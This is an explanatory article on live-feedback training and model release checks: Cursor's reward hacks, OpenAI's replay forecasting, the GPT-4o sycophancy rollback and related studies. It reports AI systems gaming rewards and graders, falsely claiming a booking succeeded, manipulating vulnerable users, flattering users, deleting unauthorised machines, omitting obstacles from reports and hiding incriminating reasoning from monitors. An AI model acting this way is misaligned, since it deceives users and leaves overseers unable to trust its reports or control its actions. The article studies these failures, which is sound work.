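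Jackson and colleagues don't give the new formula, but it could include a small penalty for questions. If an edit earns +1 when the user keeps it and −1 when the user undoes it, and a question earns 0, editing has a higher expected reward than asking only when the user is more than 50% likely to keep the edit. If a question earns −0.2, that threshold falls to 40%. Too large a penalty would make Composer guess even when a request is unclear.

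### Do real users make cheating harder?

Cursor argues that training on real use helps expose reward hacking. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users want their work done and will react badly. Their reactions make each attempted hack useful for finding flaws in the training system.

The two examples support this only weakly. Users' reactions couldn't correct the broken tool calls, because Cursor was discarding those examples. They didn't stop the needless questions either, because the reward gave too little weight to the burden those questions put on users. Cursor says it caught that problem through monitoring. Meta's chatbot also learned to say goodbye too often while training on real users' reactions.

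Monitoring also works in simulation, where there are no users. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes exercises in which the company deleted a feature from a program and had the model rebuild it. In one, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out part of the deleted code from it. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor found both tricks with automated monitoring tools.

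Still, real work removes some opportunities to cheat. When a programmer asks for a new feature, there is no finished version on the computer for the model to copy. Programmers can also check the result by running the code. But live training creates new opportunities to cheat wherever Cursor collects data or turns it into rewards. A bad live checkpoint also wastes users' time until Cursor notices and replaces it, whereas a failed simulation only wastes some computing.

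Real users therefore make cheating harder only when they can see it and their reaction affects the reward. Code that works today but has a security hole could stay in a project for months and look like a success the whole time.

### When a task takes hours

The five-hour cycle suits today's short tasks, but Cursor expects agents to work in the background for longer, perhaps returning to the user only every few hours. It expects feedback to become less frequent but clearer, because people will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

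Suppose users keep 1,000 agents busy. If each task takes 10 minutes, users can judge 30,000 results in five hours. If each task takes five hours, they can judge only 1,000. The random error in the average reward is then about 5.5 times as large, unless clearer judgements of the longer tasks make up for it. A fixed five-hour window would also favour short tasks, because longer ones would still be running when it closed. And during a ten-hour task, Cursor could release two newer checkpoints, so the feedback would apply to an old version. Cassano said Cursor was trying to shorten the cycle but would eventually have to lengthen it for this reason.

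A single reward is also less informative when the task is long. An agent's work can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and a poor final result doesn't show which decision caused it, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem. To address this for Composer 2.5, Cursor added a short hint at the point where the model went wrong. If the model called a tool that didn't exist, for example, the hint listed the available tools. Cursor then applied self-distillation to that turn only, using the hint as Kleine Buening and colleagues used users' complaints. Cursor describes using this method in the Composer 2.5 training run but doesn't describe using it in the live loop.

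If live feedback becomes scarcer, constructed tasks will probably matter more. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* reports that the model's reinforcement learning gave more weight to problems that take many hours.

### Similar loops at frontier labs

Cursor developed Grok 4.7 with SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, and is now part of a frontier developer itself. Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company in August 2026. The product became Grok Build in November, according to Bonifacic (2026) in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.

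Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says that the frontier model's training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, which recorded how developers and agents work with code. The training data also accidentally included an old copy of Cursor's code, which gave Grok 4.5 an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench. The announcement doesn't describe live updates every few hours.

Other labs' documented use of feedback is slower, including OpenAI's training on ChatGPT ratings in 2025. According to *Grok 4.20 Is Live*, a post on the vendor BASENOR's blog, Elon Musk said in March 2026 that Grok 4.20 was getting weekly upgrades and asked users for feedback. Weekly releases don't show that the feedback changed the model's weights. A lab could also retrain on feedback quickly without publishing anything about it.

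Even Cursor seems to expect its largest gains in speed to come from evaluations. In a 2026 talk, Cursor's Lee Robinson described product feedback as an outer loop and work on tests and training tasks as an inner loop, and said the company saw the most room to speed up in the inner loop. This account comes from ZenML's *Scaling Model Training Through Recursive Self-Improvement and Agent-Driven Research Automation* (2026), a third-party summary that gets the year of Composer 2.5's release wrong. The claim is still plausible, because a lab can run many experiments against its own tests at once without waiting for users to react.

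## Deciding whether a new version ships

The developer of a general chatbot has more to check before releasing a new version than Cursor does with its coding model, and no single test covers everything. When Cursor's model makes a bad edit, a programmer can usually find it by running the code, and then undo it. People ask a general chatbot about illness, money and their marriages, where a bad answer can do more damage and take longer to notice.

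### OpenAI's four checks in 2025

In May 2025, OpenAI explained the purpose of each of its four release checks. The first, offline evaluations, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. Tests like these are quick to repeat, so they are good for detecting abilities that a new version has lost, but they find only the faults that somebody thought to test for.

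Next, people who knew OpenAI's rules of behaviour well talked at length with each candidate, in spot checks that staff called "vibe checks". They could notice problems that would not show up in any score, such as an odd tone or a correct but unhelpful answer. But a few testers are unlikely to see a fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, and it is hard to weigh "this feels slightly off" against a favourable number.

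OpenAI described only its safety evaluations as blocking, meaning that a bad result could stop a launch. These dealt mostly with malicious users, but also with questions about suicide and health. For potentially frontier models, OpenAI also tested whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and had people inside and outside the company try to provoke harmful behaviour. It tested for deception and hallucination (stating false things as fact), but used those tests more to track progress than to hold back a release.

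The A/B test came last. It was the only check in which ordinary users used the model for their own problems, so it could show that people disliked a version that had scored well. OpenAI looked at thumbs ratings, which of two answers users chose, and usage.

Under this system, good ratings could outweigh the testers' doubts, as they did with the GPT-4o update of April 2025 (see "When users prefer a worse answer"). OpenAI then promised to consider blocking a launch over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good.

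### Release checks in 2026

OpenAI now starts some of these checks before its own staff can use a model. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes an alignment evaluation that the model had to pass before internal use. Internal use carries some of the risks of a launch, because an AI agent working inside the company can delete data or leak code before the model reaches any customer.

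Small updates get more attention too. In 2025 OpenAI admitted that it hadn't announced the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. By autumn 2026, its *Deployment safety* page listed separate safety documents for incremental updates. One of them, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), covers an October update and has sections on health, hallucination, deception and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). Even a minor update apparently goes through much of the full set of tests.

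A worse safety score doesn't automatically stop a launch, because the lab still has to judge how much the decline matters. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives results on difficult requests for gory content, where a score of 1 means the model never broke the policy. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.800, while the new flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.708 and the smallest new model 0.585. OpenAI pointed out the decline and released the models, adding that ChatGPT restricts such content further for users thought to be under 18. The test uses prompts chosen because earlier models handled them badly, and it leaves out the product's other safeguards, so ordinary users would see violations far less often than the scores suggest.

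A bad result can also lead to a fix. According to the system card summary covered in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI found that the GPT-6.2 models were less resistant to jailbreaks and adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse.

### What an A/B test can detect

An A/B test measures common reactions well but rare harms poorly. Suppose 5.0% of conversations with the current model get a thumbs-up, and the new version raises that to 5.2%. The test needs about 190,000 conversations in each group to detect the change, according to the formula given earlier for ratings, 16 × p × (1 − p) / d², where p is the average of the two rates. The table applies the same formula to other invented rates.

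| Event | Old version | New version | Conversations per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 5.0% | 6.0% | 8,300 |
| Thumbs-up | 5.0% | 5.2% | 190,000 |
| Harmful answer | 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| Very rare harm | 1 in a million | 1.5 in a million | 80 million |

A team that planned its test around the thumbs-up rate would stop at 190,000 conversations per group, with about 19 harmful answers expected from the old version and 28 from the new one. The typical random error in the difference between two such counts is roughly the square root of their sum, which is 6.9 here. The gap of 9 is only 1.3 times that, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large almost one time in five. The team would probably conclude, reasonably, that it had found no clear difference. But if the product handled 100 million conversations a day, the new version would give 5,000 more harmful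 answers daily than the old one.

Real tests are weaker than the table implies, because one person's conversations resemble each other and 190,000 conversations may come from only 20,000 people. Checking more measurements also produces more false alarms. If a team compares two identical versions on 20 independent measurements, and counts a difference as real if it would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

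A larger sample also doesn't help detect harm that the product never records, such as the results of bad medical advice that a user trusted. A one-week test can't show whether people become dependent on the model over six months.

### Replaying real conversations

An A/B test can measure a rare harm only if the harm happens to users. OpenAI has an alternative called deployment simulation, which takes real conversations between users and the current model and has the new model write the next answer, without sending it to any user. OpenAI began working on this method in late 2025 under the name production evaluations.

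In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast how often a candidate model will misbehave after launch. They pick user messages at random from recent traffic, which software has stripped of identifying details, and keep each conversation up to that message. The candidate model writes a reply to each, and another model grades the replies for each kind of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. The share of bad replies is the forecast. After launch, they apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

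This solves much of the sample-size problem. With a million replayed conversations for each version, the harm in the earlier example would show up in about 100 cases for one version and 150 for the other. Chance would produce a difference that large less than one time in 500. Models are getting better at recognizing tests, which makes artificial tests less informative. But OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classified replayed conversations as tests about as often as real ones (5.1% and 5.4%).

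The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and fixed the forecasts before looking at the results. However, they used an improved version of the software, finished after the model's release, so the forecasts weren't available on launch day. They made the predictions for the earlier models in retrospect.

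The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. Replay was especially good at predicting the direction of large changes. Among types of forbidden content whose rate changed by at least half, it correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's older test, made of prompts that had previously caused trouble, was right in 7 of the 13, which is about what random guessing would achieve.

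Williams and colleagues also tried a much simpler forecast, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor. Replay was closer than this forecast in only 11 of 20 categories and was no better on average. In nine categories the rate had changed by less than a factor of 1.5, so assuming no change worked well. Replay was closer in 8 of the 11 categories with larger changes, where accuracy mattered more. But nobody knows before a launch which categories will change that much, so when replay predicts a big change, a lab still has to consider that the simulation may be wrong.

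Some GPT-5 models had learned to use a web browser as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a search. Replay's forecast for this "calculator hacking" was its worst miss. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 35.2. To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates, so any remaining gap had to come from flaws in the simulation, such as tools that behaved differently, and not from a change in what users asked. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. Without those errors, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

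Replay can also reveal kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an automated search of that model's replayed answers would have found it before release. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the fault was fairly common.

The method can't reliably detect failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a run of one million. The study also left out business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files, so it covered little of the professional work that labs find hardest to observe. Because replay produces only the next answer, it can't show how the user would have reacted or whether they would have preferred the new model.

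OpenAI published experimental estimates of this kind in its system cards for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and more developed ones for GPT-5.6. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it forecast that answers breaking its rules on sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07%. OpenAI judged that the model still met its safety bar and released it. The company counted a change as significant if chance would produce it less than 10% of the time, and did not correct for testing many categories at once. With 20 categories, chance alone would produce about two significant changes, so some of the changes the card reports as significant may be noise.

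OpenAI also couldn't fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation so much since making them. This is a weakness in a method whose main advantage is that anyone with the data can compare the forecast with what happened.

OpenAI acknowledges that the most informative evidence about a model often stays with the lab that built it. Williams and colleagues therefore tried replay on the older, public conversations in WildChat. With this data, the average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the method picked the better of two models 64% of the time. An outside auditor could use the method to find large differences, but not to confirm a lab's figures.

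### Replaying an agent's work

Agents are harder to replay because they act on the world. If an unreleased model repeated last month's coding jobs on live systems, it could cause the damage the test was meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools. When the agent runs a command, this second model can look at a copy of the code from the time of the original job, the record of what happened then, a database of past commands and their results, and read-only versions of network services.

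A third model judged the realism by comparing one real session with one simulated session and choosing which was real. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the imitator had little information, and 49.5% of the time when the imitator had all the extra information. A rate of 50% would mean that the judge couldn't tell them apart.

OpenAI predicted from replays of its own staff's work that GPT-5.6 Sol would seriously overreach more often than GPT-5.5, meaning it would take more actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Monitoring of the staff's real work found increases of similar size. In one case, a user had authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it picked three others without asking and may have destroyed unsaved work. The match between the prediction and the monitoring results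 is good evidence for the method, although some replayed sessions came from a near-final version of the same model, which made the prediction easier. OpenAI considered the absolute rates low, released the model and advised users to supervise it on long coding tasks.

In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But the graders had relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely to put incriminating information there. The graders may therefore have missed some of its misbehaviour. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because GPT-6 Astra also did better on OpenAI's other alignment tests.

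### Early testers and staged release

A lab can also let a limited group use a model before everyone else. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would sometimes add an opt-in "alpha" phase for people who wanted to give direct feedback. Volunteers can explain what annoyed them, which is information an A/B test doesn't provide. But they are likely to be enthusiasts, who may forgive faults that would drive other users away, or make much heavier demands on the model than most people would.

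In a staged release, the lab widens access step by step and watches for problems. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 as a preview and planned to keep testing and coordinate with partners during that period before making it broadly available. A preview limits the number of people a fault can reach, but it can miss rare faults. If a fault never appears in n independent conversations, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper end of a 95% interval). After 30,000 conversations with no cases, the rate could still be 1 in 10,000, which would mean 10,000 cases a day in a product with 100 million daily conversations.

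The users in a preview may differ from those who use the model after release. Partners who build software would probably test a model's coding thoroughly and learn almost nothing about how it talks to a lonely teenager.

### Faults that users found first

Some faults arise after testing ends. In August and early September 2025, Claude's users reported worse or inconsistent answers, which at first looked like normal variation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Users noticed the problem before Anthropic's evaluations detected it.

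Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the decline to three separate bugs in the infrastructure that runs the model. Many users had suspected that the company was quietly saving money, and Anthropic replied that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Claude runs on hardware from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, so the same weights can give different answers depending on where a request goes. One bug affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, with more impact in the last week. These dates come from the company's incident notice, quoted in Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025).

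A benchmark can easily miss such a fault. If the fault affects 1% of requests and spoils half of the answers to them, the model would lose two or three correct answers on a 500-question test. That would lower its score by about half a percentage point, which is within the usual noise. But a programmer who sends 200 requests a day would get a spoiled answer about once a day and might well complain. A test before launch also can't catch bugs that are introduced later or that occur only on hardware the test didn't run on.

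Complaints are an unreliable sign that a model has gotten worse, though, because people complain of a decline even when nothing has changed. They are more useful when the lab can compare groups of users. For instance, if complaints had risen only among users whose requests went to one kind of chip, engineers would have known where to look.

The reaction to GPT-6.2 in November 2026 was a different kind of problem, because nothing had broken. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes the feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra as mostly negative, and he thinks the model solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted. This is one commentator's reading of the reactions he collected, not a survey. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote when he announced the models that the company had "more work ahead" on making them nice to work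 with, so OpenAI apparently knew of the weakness and released them anyway.

Labs can turn users' reports into tests for the next version. OpenAI keeps a set of ChatGPT conversations in which users flagged a factual error. On these conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol made only slightly fewer errors overall than GPT-5.5, but it repeated the flagged error significantly less often. The second result is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems, because users flagged these conversations for a particular mistake by an earlier model. Almost any new model would repeat that mistake less often, even if it made just as many other errors.

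### Repairs by instruction

When a lab finds a fault just before or after launch, it may not have time to retrain the model. It can instead change the system prompt, the instructions a product gives the model before the user's first message. The change takes effect immediately, and the lab can reverse it just as quickly.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports, under "Blocker Deception", that the GPT-6.2 models were more likely in tests than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. For example, an agent might say that it had finished a report without mentioning that a file it needed was missing. According to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, instructions that OpenAI added in Codex substantially reduce these omissions.

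The repair changed the product but not the model's weights, so the same model still has the fault without the Codex instructions. A company that builds its own agent on the API may have to write similar instructions, and may not know that it needs them. Other text in the prompt can also weaken an instruction's effect, and the instruction may have less effect by the end of a long task.

In some cases OpenAI deliberately relies on instructions. When a model operates a computer for someone, rules in the system message specify which actions, such as payments, need the user's confirmation. OpenAI says it keeps the rules there partly because it can update them quickly.

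A lab can also fix a problem with prompt instructions first and later train the fix into the model. Earlier OpenAI models needed extra cautionary instructions to keep them from overwriting users' files. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI trained the models to avoid this and dropped the instructions. In a test that placed a user's changes where the model might overwrite them, GPT-5.5 avoided overwriting them 88% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 83%. Each model finished the task correctly without overwriting anything 44% of the time. The training therefore roughly replaced the instructions, and OpenAI says it also let the model work more independently.

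## When users prefer a worse answer

Faults that users like are harder for a lab to recognise and therefore to fix. The best-documented case is an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI used people's approval both to train the model and to decide whether to release the update, which flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices

GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024. ChatGPT showed users two answers and asked which was better millions of times a day. OpenAI turned these choices into a training signal with an approach staff called LUPO, or "local user preference optimization". Sam Schechner and colleagues reported this in the Wall Street Journal in December 2025, in an article reproduced in Low's *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (2025).

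One person who worked on the model described training a language model to share users' preferences in side-by-side comparisons, then using it to "max out the score". This sounds like an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, but the article gives no formula, and OpenAI's own accounts of GPT-4o's problems don't mention LUPO.

Early versions that relied heavily on this signal improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. But one did far better than expected when OpenAI put it anonymously on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare models. Daily use of ChatGPT also rose, in what one insider called a "wow" bump. Engineers kept using the signal in later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on it too much could make the model unsafe. All of this comes from unnamed sources, and the article gives no scores.

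Users may have been right despite the flat science scores. Most people don't ask ChatGPT to do physics, and a model can get much better at writing emails without getting better at physics. But users can choose an answer for its warmth or flattery as easily as for its clarity or speed.

### The April 2025 update

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees to describe how the update came about. Engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, users preferred answers from a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

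The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the HH model felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and its praise was over the top. According to three employees, the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. But OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. On either account, the company had a reason to wait but released the model because users liked it.

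The A/B test was a poor check on this update in particular, because the update had added a reward based on thumbs ratings and the test measured those same ratings, among other things. A model trained to win approval will naturally do well on such a test. The offline evaluations also looked good, but none of them tracked sycophancy.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. Willison believes the change removed an instruction to match the user's "vibe", but OpenAI hadn't confirmed this. On Monday 28 April, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

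People liked HH in the test but hated it after release. The loudest critics were probably not typical users. Flattery may also be pleasant in one answer but irritating in the twentieth, which a rating of a single answer can't show. OpenAI's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

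The rollback removed only the worst of the sycophancy. OpenAI restored GG, a version from late March, but Altman's public complaint that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic also applied to GG. Going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG therefore became the default again for hundreds of millions of people.

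### How a small change in weights can favour flattery

OpenAI thinks several changes combined to cause the failure. Besides the new thumbs reward, the update changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Someone asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model can give a candid answer or a flattering one. The primary reward gives the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. The reward based on users' ratings gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If w is the weight on the user reward, then

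total = primary + w × user

The candid answer scores 0.2 higher on the primary reward and 0.4 lower on the user reward, so the flattering answer has the higher combined reward once w exceeds 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. The last column of the table uses the earlier formula for training with a KL penalty, with β = 0.05 and a starting model that gives each answer half the time.

| Weight w | Candid total | Flattering total | Share of flattering answers after training |
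|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 2% |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 1.10 | 1.14 | 69% |
| 1.0 | 1.30 | 1.50 | 98% |

Raising w from 0.4 to 0.6 more than doubles the flattery. The flattering answer can also outscore the candid one while w stays at 0.4. If engineers add other rewards and reduce the weight on the primary reward from 1 to 0.7, the candid answer scores 0.76 and the flattering one 0.78.

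Testing each change separately can miss this. For example, if two changes each add 0.12 to the flattering answer's score in the row where w is 0, the candid answer still leads by 0.08 with either change alone but trails by 0.04 with both. OpenAI normally tested many small adjustments independently and then combined them, so only a test of the combined model could have revealed the problem.

### Learning which users to manipulate

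Before the update, researchers had warned about training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained the version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights on simulated users' ratings. In each round, the model talked to the simulated users, another language model rated its answers thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained the model on those ratings. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

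Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model tried to book a flight with a tool that returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In a therapy setting, simulated users wanted approval for things like drug use or theft, and the model learned to encourage these acts.

Most real people wouldn't reward that, so the researchers also tried populations in which only a small share of users did. Even when that share was 2%, the model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them, while giving everyone else normal advice. The descriptions made this easier by hinting that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held when the researchers removed that hint.

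Neither of two obvious remedies solved the problem. Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the total, reduced the harm in the therapy setting only slightly, even though the model's scores on safety benchmarks improved. Using GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the model from lying about bookings, but it began to talk people out of booking instead. Standard sycophancy tests often showed little or no change, and they showed none for the model that targeted 2% of users.

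The experiment used small models and simulated users, in settings that rewarded manipulation. Later cases with real users made the basic mechanism more credible. Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye because users responded with hearts, and HH learned to flatter. But these faults affected users in general, and neither case shows a model singling out vulnerable people.

Such targeting, if it occurred, would be hard to detect with A/B tests. After August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a new model raised the thumbs-up rate in a group of that size from 5% to 10%, the overall rate would rise by only 0.0035 percentage points. The lab probably wouldn't notice such a small change, and if it did, the change would look like an improvement.

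### What flattery does to people

Several recent trials tested whether people prefer agreeable models and whether those models affect their judgement. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reported the largest effects. It first compared 11 models with people and found that, on average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. The models also took the writer's side in 51% of Reddit posts where the forum's community had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

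Three experiments with 2,405 participants then tested the consequences. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a critical model. After eight exchanges, those who used the sycophantic model rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who used the critical one, and were 10% less willing to apologise or take other steps to repair the relationship. They also rated the model's answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to return to it. A lab that compared the models only on ratings and return visits would therefore have chosen the sycophantic one, even though it made people less willing to repair their relationships.

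The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of sycophancy, because the other model disapproved of the user's actions and there was no neutral model. In the real conflicts, nobody knew who had been right, so some people may have had good reason to stand firm. The hypothetical conflicts avoid this second problem because they were taken from cases where the crowd had judged the person to be in the wrong, and the effects were larger there.

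*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) added a neutral model and followed people for longer. In the main study, 1,364 people were assigned a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model, or no model, for three weeks. Compared with the neutral group, people with the sycophantic model felt more understood by it, and the feeling grew over time. They became almost as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real social interactions slightly lower than the neutral group did (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7), but spent no less time with other people.

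In a separate study, 500 people tried all three models without labels, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one as the model they most wanted to continue with. They chose it mainly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. Those who chose the challenging model were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

Other evidence suggests that the demand for flattery has limits. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) tested AI advice on 1,500 people across 30 kinds of decision, from moral choices to objective problems. The model was measurably sycophantic, but on average its advice moved people away from their initial leanings, because its information outweighed the flattery. Making the model more sycophantic weakened this benefit. Participants did not prefer greater sycophancy, and leading models were not becoming more sycophantic over time.

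*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, November 2026) helps reconcile these findings. The study compared four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. System prompts made one put accuracy before agreement and two others sycophantic to different degrees, while the default version had no special instructions. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed a wrong answer on factual questions, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the default 59.6% and the most sycophantic 8.7%.

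The researchers then had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. Another 198 people used one for feedback on their emails. People found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. But the sycophantic versions did not score significantly better than the default, and the quality of the finished emails didn't differ significantly. Users may penalise a model for contradicting them without rewarding more flattery than they are used to. However, each study had only about 50 people per version, so it could have missed a modest preference for flattery.

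The trials' results are most consistent for conversations about people's own lives, where being understood matters and there is seldom an answer to check. They provide less reason to distrust users' ratings of a spreadsheet formula.

### LM Arena as a public version of the same signal

LM Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, collects the same kind of judgement as ChatGPT's side-by-side choices. As *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) explains, a visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the more helpful one. The site uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the votes into ratings like those of chess players. On the standard chess scale, a model with a 50-point lead should win about 57% of comparisons. Hiding the names prevents voters from favouring a brand, and the prompts are more varied than any fixed test. But developers can tune a model to the formats and subjects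 popular on the site.

Meta's Llama 4 showed how much such tuning could raise a model's rank. In April 2025, Meta announced the open model Llama 4 Maverick with a rating that put it second on LM Arena's leaderboard. The rating belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, which Meta had not released. LM Arena changed its rules and said Meta should have made this clearer. When LM Arena added the version people could download, it ranked 32nd.

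Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argued that the problem was wider. The paper found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before the Llama 4 release and that large companies could test many versions and publish only the best result. It also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, which would help them learn what voters like. The researchers acknowledged that the site began as an academic project and that some of the problems may have built up through concessions to large providers.

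LM Arena disputed several of the figures and the paper's simulations. It said that any developer could submit more models for testing, and that one purpose of testing before release was to let developers find the version people liked best.

This dispute is partly about luck and partly about what the votes measure. Suppose that 27 variants are equally good and that the random error in each rating is typically 8 points. The highest-rated variant will appear about 16 points better than it is, purely by chance. Fresh votes after release would correct this. But if voters actually prefer one variant, its lead will persist however many votes come in. LM Arena can reasonably call that result fair, since it set out to measure what people prefer, but the lead isn't evidence that the variant's answers are more accurate.

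A high leaderboard position also has commercial value. In his December 2025 memo declaring a "code red", Altman called for "better use of user signals" and wrote that OpenAI should be at the top of "things like LM arena". Eight months earlier, giving such signals too much weight had contributed to the failed update.

### Models can learn to please a grader too

A lab could give users less influence and rely more on automated graders, but models can also learn to produce what those graders score highly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on OpenAI's o3 by fine-tuning copies of the model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and other documents about what different parties wanted. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. Another learned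 the reverse.

Each copy then got a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete the task only by using it. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise.

| Stage of o3's reinforcement learning | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
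| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Changing the belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early stage and multiplied them by about 68 at the late stage.

The researchers also tested choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, where neither answer was better. Across four stages of training and 14 coding tests, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or OpenAI's leadership. How it chose between users and leadership changed comparatively little. The model had apparently become more sensitive to graders in particular, not just to anything it read in the documents.

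The trend was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. The checkpoints came from a training run without safety training, so they don't show how the released o3 behaved. The study also concerned automated graders of code, not users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It is still relevant to any attempt to fix sycophancy with a better grader, because a model could learn to be candid only when it expects a test for sycophancy.

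### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch. It also said it would give more weight to spot checks, add sycophancy tests to its release process, improve its A/B tests and explain each update's known limitations. It said it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily and let them choose among personalities.

The later evidence on these changes is mixed. OpenAI said it adjusted training to keep user feedback from having too much influence. It described GPT-5, released in August 2025, as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better at detecting mental-health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. In October, OpenAI reported that another update had reduced by 65% the rate of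 answers that broke its mental-health guidelines. Many things changed between these models, so it is impossible to tell how much any one promised change contributed.

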